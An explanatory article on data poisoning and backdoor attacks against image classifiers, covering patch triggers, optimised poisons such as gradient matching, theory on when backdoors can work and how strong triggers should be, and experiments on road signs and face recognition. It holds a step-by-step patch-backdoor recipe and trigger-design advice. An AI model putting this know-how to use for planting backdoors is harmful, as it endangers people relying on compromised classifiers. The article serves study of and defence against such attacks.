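# Patch backdoors and optimised poisons: data poisoning by a fixed rule and by optimisation

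## Data poisoning, backdoors and the two ways of making a poison

Data poisoning is the alteration of part of a machine-learning model's training data to control how the trained model behaves. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the model's answers on a collection of examples come close to the examples' labels. Someone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without direct access to it. The practice predates modern image recognition. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Spam filters were a later target. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes how a competitor could flood an inbox with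 junk mail that mentions a supplier by name, until the filter associates the name with spam and blocks the supplier's real offers.

Most research on poisoning neural networks uses image classifiers. The victim gathers labelled photographs and trains a network to sort new photographs into the same classes. Studies often use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour training images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as trucks, deer and frogs, or ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs. The attacker tampers with the data the victim gathers. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, point to Open Images, a dataset of about 9 million items scraped from a wide range of sources, many of them unknown, and observe that proper vetting is often infeasible at that scale. An attacker may leave doctored pictures online and wait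 for a scraper to collect them, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, or may send them straight to a service that learns from what its users upload.

Some attackers want to make a model err on so many kinds of inputs that nobody can use it, which NIST calls availability poisoning. This lowers the model's ordinary accuracy figures, so the victim has a fair chance of noticing. Integrity attacks, the subject here, leave the model working normally except on the inputs the attacker cares about. They therefore have to preserve clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the patch backdoor, includes this requirement in its description of the attack. The user holds back a set of test images and rejects any network whose accuracy on them falls below a threshold.

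### A pasted square and a computed noise

The simplest integrity attack requires little more than basic image editing. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) pasted a 4 by 4 pixel patch onto CIFAR-10 training images of one class, which is truck in their illustration. A network trained on these images learns to associate the patch with trucks, because an identical patch is easier to learn than the varied shapes of trucks. When the attacker pastes the same patch onto a picture of something else, such as a deer, the network labels it a truck. The patch is called the trigger because it activates the attack at test time, and poisoning that works through a trigger is a backdoor attack. This poison is also rule-based, meaning that the attacker applies one fixed recipe to every chosen image without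 using a model.

The other family includes triggerless targeted poisoning. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) added faint noise to photographs of labrador retrievers, altering 0.1 per cent of a training set. The dogs still looked like dogs and kept their correct label. A network newly trained on that set classified one particular photograph of an otter as a dog, although nobody had altered the otter photograph or put it into the training data.

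The noise on the labradors is an optimised poison. Geiping and colleagues computed it so that training on the doctored dogs would push the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the otter under the false label "dog". To find such noise, the attacker expresses this goal as a quantity to minimise and runs gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, each in a direction that lowers that quantity. The exact task is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose outer goal depends on the solution of an inner one, here the victim's entire training. For deep networks, attackers can only solve it approximately.

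Unlike pasting a square onto images, computing poisons by gradient descent requires a network, and the attacker rarely has the victim's. The attacker therefore usually trains a substitute, called a surrogate model. Cinà and colleagues describe how the attacker gathers data resembling the victim's, trains the surrogate on it, computes the poisons against the surrogate and releases them in the hope that they also work on the victim's model. Their chance of working depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's full model. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not even know the architecture, which is the network's layout of layers and connections. *Witches' Brew* starts from a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting values of the parameters or the order in which the victim will process the images.

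### Labels, pixels and budgets

An attacker who also controls the labels has an easier job. Gu and colleagues put a patch on a training image and changed its label to the class they wanted, so that a stop sign with a sticker went into the training data as a speed-limit sign. This is a dirty-label poison, because a human who compared the image with its label would see that the label is wrong. A clean-label poison keeps the label a human would give. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic because the attacker often doesn't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software then labels it. Clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

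A "clean-label" poison is correctly labelled, but the tampering may still be visible. Borgnia and colleagues, for example, added a visible square to images of trucks and kept the true label. Schwarzschild and colleagues use the term more strictly, for poisons that also look natural. They found that several published "clean-label" methods did not meet this standard, including one that had made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable.

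Researchers limit the size of the changes, and the two families usually have different limits. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels.

- An ℓ0 bound limits how many pixels may change. A 4 × 4 patch alters 16 of the 1,024, about 1.6 per cent, and each of the 16 may take any colour at all.
- An ℓ∞ bound limits how far any one pixel may change. Under a bound of 8, all 1,024 pixels may change, but no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere between 120 and 136. (Authors write this bound either as 8 or as 8/255.)

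A white patch pasted over that mid-grey would change the value by 127 steps, almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ bound. Noise over the whole image would break any sensible ℓ0 bound. Patches are commonly paired with ℓ0 limits and computed noise with ℓ∞ limits, so "a small change" means different things in the two literatures. These pairings are not necessary, because an attacker can also blend a fixed pattern weakly into a whole picture, or use gradient descent to choose the colours inside a small patch.

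The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker may alter. Papers mostly give it as a percentage, which is a poor basis for comparison without the size of the dataset. In the tests that Schwarzschild and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10, the attacker gets 25 poisons among 2,500 images in one setting and 500 among 50,000 in another, both of which are 1 per cent. When they held the share at 1 per cent and varied the size of the dataset, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend, and one method did better than another on a small dataset but worse on a large one.

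The attack success rate also measures different things for the two kinds of attack. For a backdoor, an experimenter can train one model, put the trigger on a thousand test images and report the share that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A rate of 90 per cent then means that the backdoor works on nine in ten of the images that carry its trigger. Triggerless targeted poisoning aims at a single image, so each trained model yields one success or one failure, and the experimenter has to repeat the whole process with new targets and newly trained models to get a percentage. Here, 90 per cent means that nine in ten attempts to poison a model succeeded. Borgnia and colleagues averaged 20 such runs for the computed poison, and Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 in most of their tests. With 20 runs, each success is worth five percentage points, and a measured rate of 90 per cent has a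 standard error of nearly seven points.

### How the victim trains

The earlier layers of an image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, which record things like edges, textures and shapes. The last layer sorts images into classes by drawing straight boundaries between their features. Each attack assumes one of three ways of training the network.

In training from scratch, the victim starts with random parameters and learns everything from the collected data, including the poisons. In fine-tuning of all layers, the victim downloads a network that someone else trained on clean data and continues training all its parameters on the collected data. In last-layer retraining, the victim freezes the downloaded feature layers and trains only the final layer. Many authors call last-layer retraining "transfer learning", though some also use the term for fine-tuning all layers.

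*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) ranks last-layer retraining as the easiest case for the attacker, fine-tuning as harder and training from scratch as the hardest. In last-layer retraining the feature layers are frozen, so if they are also public, the attacker can run each poison through them and see where it will land among the features of other images. Fine-tuning adjusts those layers, which changes the features of both the poison and the images around it. In training from scratch, the victim starts from random values, so the features do not yet exist when the attacker computes the poison. A success rate measured on a frozen network is therefore weak evidence of how an optimised poison will fare when the victim trains from scratch.

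*BadNets*, the paper that made the patch backdoor famous, gave the attacker more control than any of these. Its user hands the whole training job to an outside firm, and that firm is the attacker, able to alter the data, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues still mostly poisoned the data. According to Goldblum and colleagues, other researchers showed in the same year that the method works without access to the training, and with significantly fewer poisoned examples. The patch backdoor therefore belongs among attacks that require only the ability to alter data.

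### Two questions that are easy to merge

Borgnia and colleagues chose a patch backdoor and *Witches' Brew* for their experiments because the pair covers the poisoning literature "from two sides". That is a sensible way to test a defence, but whether an attack uses a trigger is a separate question from whether its poisons are made by hand or computed. The pairing can leave the impression that backdoors are crude and hand-made, while triggerless poisons are computed.

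One difference between attacks is whether the test input carries a trigger, which depends on what the attacker can do after the victim has deployed the model. *Witches' Brew* gives the example of a scanner that classifies luggage and an attacker who wants one particular suitcase to pass as safe. If the attacker knows the suitcase in advance and cannot mark it, the poison has to work without a trigger. An attacker who can add a sticker gains a lot by using one as a trigger, because the same sticker should work on suitcases nobody had thought of when the victim trained the model. Most surveys, including those by NIST and by Goldblum and colleagues, sort attacks by whether they use a trigger.

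The other question is whether the attacker made the poison by a fixed rule or by optimisation, which depends on what the attacker knew and could compute beforehand. Any answer to one question can go with any answer to the other.

A triggerless attack can follow a rule. The most direct way to have a photograph of an otter classified as a dog is to add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog", which Geiping and colleagues say an unconstrained attacker would do. NIST describes false labels as an effective targeted attack for anyone who controls the labelling. Watermarking is a less obvious method, in which the attacker lays a faint copy of the otter over photographs of dogs without changing their labels.

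Backdoors can also be optimised. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker takes correctly labelled images of the desired class and computes small changes that bring their features close to those of patched images. The patch never appears in the training data but works as a trigger at test time. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) pursues the same aim against networks trained from scratch, and reports that the earlier method is not effective against them. It retrains the surrogate from time to time while computing the poisons, so that the surrogate better reflects how a network responds to them.

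| | Poison made by a rule | Poison made by optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Test input carries a trigger** | Patch backdoor of Gu and colleagues: the same patch on training images and on later inputs | Hidden-trigger backdoor: computed changes in training, a patch only at test time |
| **Test input is unmodified** | Mislabelled copy of the target, or watermarking with a faint copy of it | Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew* |

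Backdoors occupy the top row of the table and rule-based poisons the left column, so only the top-left cell holds attacks that are both. Some attacks combine a fixed rule with optimisation. One clean-label backdoor first adds computed noise that makes an image harder to recognise, then pastes an ordinary patch on top. It counts as an optimised backdoor because part of the poison is computed using a model. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran a triggerless optimised attack, they first watermarked each training image with the target at 30 per cent opacity, then optimised from there.

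Papers use these terms more loosely than the table does. *Witches' Brew* describes its method as, in effect, a backdoor that only one specific image triggers. "Targeted" can mean either that the attacker picks the image or that the attacker picks the wrong answer.

Patch backdoors and gradient matching are diagonally opposite in the table because they differ in both whether they use a trigger and whether they optimise the poison. They often differ in pixel bound too, and any of these differences could explain a gap in success rates. Isolating the effect of the fixed rule requires a comparison within a row, such as a pasted patch against a hidden trigger with the same training and budget.

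## The patch backdoor as a special case: the argument and the theorems

To compare a fixed rule with optimisation, we need one statement of the attacker's goal that covers both. Borgnia and colleagues provide one by writing every poisoning attack as a bilevel problem, and they treat the patch backdoor as a shortcut to solving it.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose the victim has N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and the attacker may alter P of them, where P is much smaller than N. To alter an image, the attacker adds a perturbation Δᵢ, a list with one number for each colour value in the picture. Δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker leaves alone, and Δ without a subscript stands for all the perturbations together. The attacker also has some target inputs zⱼ and wants the trained network to give them the wrong labels tⱼ. In simplified notation, the problem is:

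> Outer level: choose Δ from the allowed set A to minimise Σⱼ L(F(zⱼ; θ(Δ)), tⱼ)
>
> Inner level: θ(Δ) is a value of θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

F(x; θ) is the network's output for input x when its parameters are θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from a given label. The inner level is the victim's training. The trained parameters are written θ(Δ) because they depend on the attacker's changes to the images, Δ. The outer level measures how far the trained network is from giving the attacker's wrong labels to the targets. The poisoning budget P and a bound on pixel changes define the allowed set A.

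For a deep network, the attacker can't solve this exactly. Evaluating a single choice of Δ takes a complete training run. Improving Δ by gradient descent would require tracing how a change to one pixel affects the final network through every step of training, a calculation that *Sleeper Agent* describes as intractable. The inner level also has many solutions. Which one the victim reaches depends partly on the random starting values, so a Δ that is ideal for one training run may not be ideal for the next.

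Borgnia and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as "choosing the optimal Δ directly based on a given rule". Pasting the patch is such a rule, whereas gradient matching and other computed attacks minimise an approximation to the full problem.

### Why a candidate solution need not be the best one

The word "optimal" in that description is too strong. The optimum is the Δ in A with the lowest outer loss, so a rule whose Δ also lies in A can match that loss but not beat it. Borgnia and colleagues don't prove that patch insertion matches it, and the two equations don't imply that it does.

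*Narcissus* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes a clean-label backdoor with a computed trigger and attributes the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks to their arbitrary choice of trigger. It therefore searches the allowed triggers for the one that most lowers a model's loss on the target class when added to images of that class. The ideal model for this search does not exist yet when the attacker designs the trigger, so the attacker uses a surrogate.

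An attacker who optimises on a surrogate doesn't reach the optimum either. A rule can therefore beat a computed poison without contradicting anything above.

It is more accurate to make the weaker claim that the patch backdoor is one candidate among many in the general problem, but the equations need some changes before this claim holds.

First, the trigger does not appear in them. The targets zⱼ are a fixed list of inputs, which suits an attack on one photograph of an otter. A backdoor attacker wants the patch to work on photographs that nobody has taken yet, and a fixed list of patched photographs does not capture this goal. *Sleeper Agent* instead averages the outer loss over images x from a source class, adding the trigger p to each so that the network's input is x + p. The patch backdoor then corresponds to setting Δᵢ = p on the poisoned images. (A pasted patch overwrites the pixels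 beneath it, so the added numbers actually differ from picture to picture.) The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) also treats backdoor poisoning as a bilevel problem.

The equations also keep the labels yᵢ fixed, so they cover clean-label attacks, such as the patched trucks of Borgnia and colleagues, but not dirty-label attacks, such as the relabelled stop signs of Gu and colleagues. Covering dirty-label attacks requires letting the attacker choose labels as well as perturbations.

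The allowed sets are a harder problem because Borgnia and colleagues put an ℓ0 bound on the patch and an ℓ∞ bound on the computed noise, so the two attacks have different sets A. The best Δ under one bound doesn't limit how well a rule can do under the other. *Sleeper Agent* has the same mismatch within a single attack. Its trigger is a small, colourful patch, but its ℓ∞ bound prevents the attacker from putting that patch into the training images. The naive backdoor breaks this bound, so it isn't even a weak solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agent* addresses. The optimum over a larger set containing both patches and faint noise would be at least as good as either attack, but neither the patch backdoor nor *Witches' Brew* searches that set.

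With these changes, the problem is broad enough to include the patch backdoor as a special case, meaning that the backdoor is one permitted choice of images, labels and trigger. How good a choice it is depends on the inner level, and can be worked out exactly for a very small model.

### A classifier with one weight to learn

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The content c is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. The patch reading p is zero on every clean input. The classifier computes the score c + w·p and labels the input positive if the score is above zero. A large clean dataset has already fixed the weight on c at 1, so only w remains to be learned. Training minimises the squared differences between scores and labels, plus a penalty λw² that discourages large weights. The clean data do not affect w, because their p is zero.

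The attacker takes m negative examples, adds a patch of size s and changes their labels to +1. Each now has the score −1 + ws, which is 2 − ws short of its label, so training minimises

> m(2 − ws)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 2ms/(ms² + λ). At test time, a patch of the same size adds

> ws = 2ms²/(ms² + λ)

to the score. A patched negative starts at −1 and becomes positive when ws exceeds 1, which happens when ms² exceeds λ. With λ = 10, the attacker needs 11 poisons if the patch has size 1, but only 3 if it has size 2. Clean accuracy does not change at all, since w has no effect when p is zero. The attacker needed control of the labels and a patch reading that clean data leave at zero, but no surrogate model.

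Suppose instead that the attacker cannot change the labels, and patches m positive examples. Each has the score 1 + ws and the label +1, so training minimises m(ws)² + λw², and the solution is w = 0 for any m. The content alone already gives the correct score, so any weight on the patch would only increase the loss.

The exact zero comes from the squared loss, which penalises a score for overshooting its label. The logistic loss, commonly used to train classifiers, does not. For a positive label it equals log(1 + e^(−score)), which keeps falling as the score rises, so training gives the patch some weight even when the content is sufficient. With this loss and the same λ = 10 and s = 1, the attack succeeds with 168 correctly labelled poisons, compared with 41 relabelled ones. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons on deep networks too.

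Optimisation gives the attacker another way around the labels. Return to the squared loss with s = 1, and suppose the attacker computes faint noise that lowers the content reading of each patched positive from 1 to 1 − a. A person still sees a correctly labelled positive image. The score is now 1 − a + w, training minimises m(a − w)² + λw², and the result is

> w = ma/(m + λ)

When a = 2, the classifier gives the content the value −1, the same value it gives a negative. The formula becomes the one for relabelled negatives, and 11 poisons are again enough. When a = 1.5, the attacker needs 21. When a is 1 or less, no number of poisons is enough, because w is always below a.

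In this model, the computed noise takes the place of the false label. To compute it, the attacker must know how the victim's classifier will respond to the content, which in practice means training a surrogate. The pixel bound limits how large *a* can be. A real network learns to use the content and the patch at the same time, whereas here the weight on the content stays fixed.

### Which patches can work

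The attacker succeeded in this example largely because it had an input that clean data never use. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this observation into a general condition for dirty-label backdoors.

The setting has two classes and a true classifier that labels every input correctly. The learner has a fixed collection of possible classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries, and chooses one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker chooses a patch function, which can alter inputs in any way that leaves their true labels unchanged. The attacker draws examples from outside the target class, applies the patch function, labels them as the target class and adds them to the training set. In a spam filter, for example, the attacker could add an unusual character to junk mail and label it "not spam".

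For the attack to succeed, the collection must contain a classifier that fits all the clean and poisoned examples without error. The learner must also have a high probability of choosing a classifier that gives the target label to nearly all patched inputs from the other class. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) presents this as an extension of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner must reach a low error rate with high probability from a limited random sample.

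Whether such an attack exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity, which measures how much irrelevant information the collection of classifiers can memorise on top of the real task. The collection can memorise k non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs if, for every way of giving each set a positive or negative label, it contains a classifier that assigns those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability one. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which some k sets can be memorised. For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that the attacker can produce by applying an allowed patch function to the non-target class.

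Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor can succeed if the capacity is at least one and is impossible if the capacity is zero. If the capacity is k, the attacker can plant k different triggers at once, each with its own output.

For linear classifiers, if the inputs have d dimensions but the clean data lie in a subspace of only q dimensions, the capacity is at least d − q, so each unused dimension leaves room for a trigger. The two-number example above has d = 2 and q = 1. Manoj and Blum also prove that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability when d is large enough compared with q and the clean data keep some distance from the boundary between the classes. The attacker therefore doesn't have to know which subspace the data occupy.

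The paper also shows that the capacity is zero when the data spread through every part of a convex region and the classifiers are linear with boundaries through the origin. Any such classifier that mislabelled patched inputs within the region would also mislabel some ordinary ones.

An attacker who controls labels therefore only needs a trigger that moves inputs to where clean data do not occur. The attack does not require an optimised trigger, though optimisation might reduce the number of poisons needed. The capacity condition does not rank triggers by that number. The number of poisons that suffices in the proof does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned percentage can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. The sufficient number does grow with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the collection of classifiers can label in every possible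 combination. For a network with millions of parameters, it would be far larger than the number of poisons used in real attacks.

The proof also assumes that the learner does not check for poisoning. In another theorem, Manoj and Blum consider linear classifiers where the patch moves each input by no more than the margin, the distance between the clean data and the best boundary. A learner that requires a margin this wide cannot fit a heavily contaminated training set without some loss, so a victim who expected a perfect fit has reason to suspect poisoning. A small trigger can therefore be easier to detect than a large one, at least for someone who monitors the training loss rather than inspecting the images.

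### How many poisons are needed

In the two-number example, a single relabelled poison (m = 1) works if its patch is strong enough. With λ = 10, the patch size s must exceed the square root of 10, about 3.2. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar trade-off between the number of poisons and their strength for much more general data.

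Their poison is a bare pattern, without any photograph underneath. The attacker picks a random direction, scales it to length r, labels it +1 and adds it to the training set. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same pattern to any input. For a linear classifier that the victim trains with a penalty on large weights, the attack works with high probability if

> r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

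Here n is the number of training examples, and R is the length of the longest clean example vector. C sets the importance of fitting the data relative to keeping the weights small. τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between any clean example and the random pattern, which measures how closely they line up. Together, the clean examples can work against the pattern by at most nτR, and the poison vector has to be long enough to overcome this.

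If the attacker knows a direction that clean data do not use, such as a pixel that is blank in every image, this pull vanishes and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. The best linear classifier on the poisoned data then gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as the best one on clean data, so the two cannot be distinguished by their accuracy on clean inputs.

Peinemann and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the quantities n, R and C, and the range of the model's outputs. The attacker doesn't need to see any training example. According to their review, earlier proofs of one-poison attacks required the attacker to know the entire training set or the exact distribution it came from.

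The general bound is very loose for large datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each a list of 3,072 colour values. The probability that a random direction has a cosine below 0.1 with every image is above 99 per cent. Setting τ = 0.1 in the bound gives a poison more than 5,000 times as long as the longest clean image. Peinemann and colleagues needed far shorter poisons in their experiments. On all five classification datasets they tested, including a version of CIFAR-10 that separates vehicles from animals, one poison was enough to give every patched test input the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image.

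The trigger on CIFAR-10, however, was about four times as long as the longest clean image, and a pattern that strong would obscure any photograph. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside, so their result concerns what one poison can do when nobody inspects the data.

The proof extends to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The extension assumes very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and no bias terms, which are the constants that networks normally add at each unit. Without biases, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies the output by ten, so the attacker can strengthen the trigger until it outweighs the rest of the picture. The extension does not cover an ordinary image classifier with biases.

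For someone choosing a trigger by rule, the theorem suggests looking for directions in which clean data barely vary and then making the trigger strong enough to succeed. This approach needs no gradient descent and little information, but a tight ℓ∞ bound would rule out the strong trigger it requires.

### How strong to make the trigger, and where to point it

In the two-number example, a larger patch always helped because the attacker used the same size in training and at test time. In practice, the test-time trigger is often limited, for example by the size of a sticker on a road sign, while the attacker can make the training patch as strong as they like. If the test patch has size 1 and the training patch has size r, then with m = 40 relabelled poisons and λ = 10, the learned weight is w = 80r/(40r² + 10), and a patched negative gets the score −1 + w.

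| Patch size in training | Learned weight w | Score of a patched negative at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.49 | −0.51 |

The attack works when the size of the training patch is between about 0.13 and 1.87, and fails outside that range. A very weak patch changes the model too little. A very strong one lets the classifier fit the poisons with a small weight, so the modest patch used at test time has little effect.

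A rule can work without being optimal. The obvious rule, stamping the same patch in training and at test time, succeeds here with a score of +0.60, but a training patch half that size gives exactly +1, the label the attacker wanted, and brings the outer loss to zero.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove that the same curve appears in high dimensions. They model each class as a Gaussian cloud of points, with both clouds spreading in the same way around different centres. The attacker takes some negative examples, adds a trigger of strength α and relabels them as positive, and the victim trains a linear classifier with a penalty. For the squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction follows a formula of the form

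> Kα/(B + Dα²)

where K, B and D do not depend on α. This is the formula for w in the small example, with α as the patch size. It rises to a single peak at α = √(B/D) and then declines towards zero. Flynn and colleagues also prove that a finite peak exists for a broader family of losses, including the logistic loss.

Clean accuracy, by contrast, keeps rising in their analysis as the training trigger gets stronger. Weak poisons look much like negatives with the wrong label, so they shift the boundary away from the one that suits the clean data. Strong poisons lie so far out that the classifier fits them easily, and the clean examples then largely determine the boundary. An attacker who makes the training trigger too strong therefore gets a model that passes accuracy tests more easily but responds less to the backdoor.

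Flynn and colleagues checked this on a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training set with a 2 × 2 pixel patch in a corner, kept the test trigger at a fixed strength and averaged the results over 25 runs. Attack success again peaked at a finite training strength, and clean accuracy increased with training strength. Their proofs do not cover deep networks, and both the theory and this experiment involve only two classes and relabelled poisons.

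Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that, for a given strength, the best trigger points along the direction in which clean data vary least. They found the same pattern numerically with logistic regression and with the ResNet-18. A large weight on a direction with a lot of natural variation would add noise to the scores of clean examples, so training tends to keep that weight small. A weight on a nearly constant direction adds almost no noise. The unused directions in the other two papers are the extreme case, with no variation. The theorem also assumes that the trigger has almost no overlap with the difference between the two classes, which they consider reasonable for small local patches.

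In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next account for little of the natural variation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, used this to derive a fixed trigger mathematically. They looked for the pattern that shifts images the most relative to their natural variation, under a limit on how far each pixel may move. The exact answer depends on statistics of the victim's data, which the attacker lacks, so they instead assumed that neighbouring pixels are similar in general and restricted the trigger to changes in brightness.

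Let gᵢ be the change at pixel i, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under these assumptions, the quantity to maximise is a weighted sum of the squares gᵢ² and the squared differences (gᵢ − gⱼ)² between neighbouring pixels. A squared difference is at most 4, when one pixel is at +1 and its neighbour at −1. A checkerboard achieves this for every pair of neighbours, so no other pattern does better, and only the same checkerboard with light and dark swapped does equally well.

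The attacker adds a faint checkerboard to some correctly labelled images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 95.72 per cent from 20 poisons among 50,000 images, with no colour value changed by more than 10 out of 255. In their tests, the attack outperformed the other clean-label attacks with a comparable limit on pixel changes, including several that compute their poisons with a surrogate model. The optimality proof covers the separation between clean and triggered images, which does not by itself explain this success. Yang and colleagues use experiments to address the separate question of whether a network learns to connect the pattern with the target label.

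## Experiments with fixed triggers

Researchers were testing whether networks connect a fixed pattern with a label long before anyone derived a checkerboard, and they used much cruder patterns. In 2017 Gu and colleagues used a bright pixel, some digital stickers and a Post-it note. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Choose a pattern, a position and a target class, such as a white square, the bottom-right corner and "truck".
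2. Pick some training images at random, usually from other classes, and paste the pattern onto each.
3. Change the labels of these images to the target class.
4. Leave the victim to train on the mixture of clean and stamped images in the ordinary way.
5. Once the model is in use, paste the same pattern in the same place on any image it should misread.

The attacker can finish the first three steps before the victim has even chosen an architecture.

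### Digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network was convolutional, which means it slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5 per cent of test digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so the triggers used inputs that are unused in clean data, as in the two-number example above.

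The single-pixel attack was tested on all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. For each pair, the network was trained to read stamped copies of one digit as the other. The attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of the stamped test images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, every stamped digit was relabelled as the next one up, so that a stamped 3 became a 4. The network then had to read the digit as well as detect the pixel, but it still gave the attacker's label on more than 99 per cent of stamped images.

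The attack also worked when stamped images made up only 10 per cent of the training set, a large share by later standards. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust training settings such as the step size before training converged, which someone who only supplies data could not have done.

The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note placed on the sign. Stop signs with a trigger got the label "speed limit".

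| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy with the yellow square and the flower would probably pass a user's acceptance test. The results look worse for speed-limit signs, the class whose label the attacker gave to the poisoned images. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a user who checked each class separately would have had more reason for suspicion.

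Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

### Glasses, cartoons and an attacker who sees nothing

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who does not control the training. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, sees none of the victim's training images and can only add a few labelled photographs, as an insider on a data-collection team might. The victim trains a face recogniser from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attacker wants the system to mistake anyone who shows the trigger for one chosen person, perhaps an employee with access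 to the building. An attempt counted as a success only if the system was more than 85 per cent confident.

One of their methods blends a pattern into the whole photograph:

> poisoned image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × photograph

The blend ratio α sets how visible the pattern is. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a fixed image of random noise. At a ratio of 0.2 the cartoon looks like a watermark, while the noise is hard to notice. The attacker can use a low ratio in training, where somebody might inspect the images, and a higher one at test time. The noise pattern gave these success rates:

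| Blend ratio in training | Poisons | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

More poisons and a stronger test pattern both helped the attack throughout. A stronger training pattern helped with 115 poisons when the test pattern was also fairly strong, but at a test ratio of 0.1 it weakened the attack at every poison budget. This fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that training with too strong a trigger can make a weaker trigger less effective at test time.

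Blending changes every pixel, which is impractical for an attacker standing in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues therefore also pasted pictures of glasses onto faces, so that the attacker only has to wear a matching pair. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisons gave a success rate of around 90 per cent, and clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean network's 97.83 per cent. Glasses of a different design never set off the backdoor.

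The 57 poisons are about 0.01 per cent of the dataset, partly because it has so many classes. The dataset has an average of roughly 470 images per person, and 57 is about an eighth of that.

Chen and colleagues also report success with only 5 poisons in a different attack. They added slightly noisy copies of one face photograph under another person's name, and the system misidentified further noisy copies of that photograph in all ten runs. This attack is similar to the mislabelled copy described earlier, and it gives the attacker no pattern that other people can wear.

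The experimenters also photographed five friends from five angles wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses. Digitally edited poisons were not enough, so for each person tested they added 20 real photographs of the other four wearing the glasses. With 40 poisons in total, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every photograph of two people. Even with 200 poisons, they failed in some photographs of the other three, and the reading glasses did worse. Later results are also mixed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.
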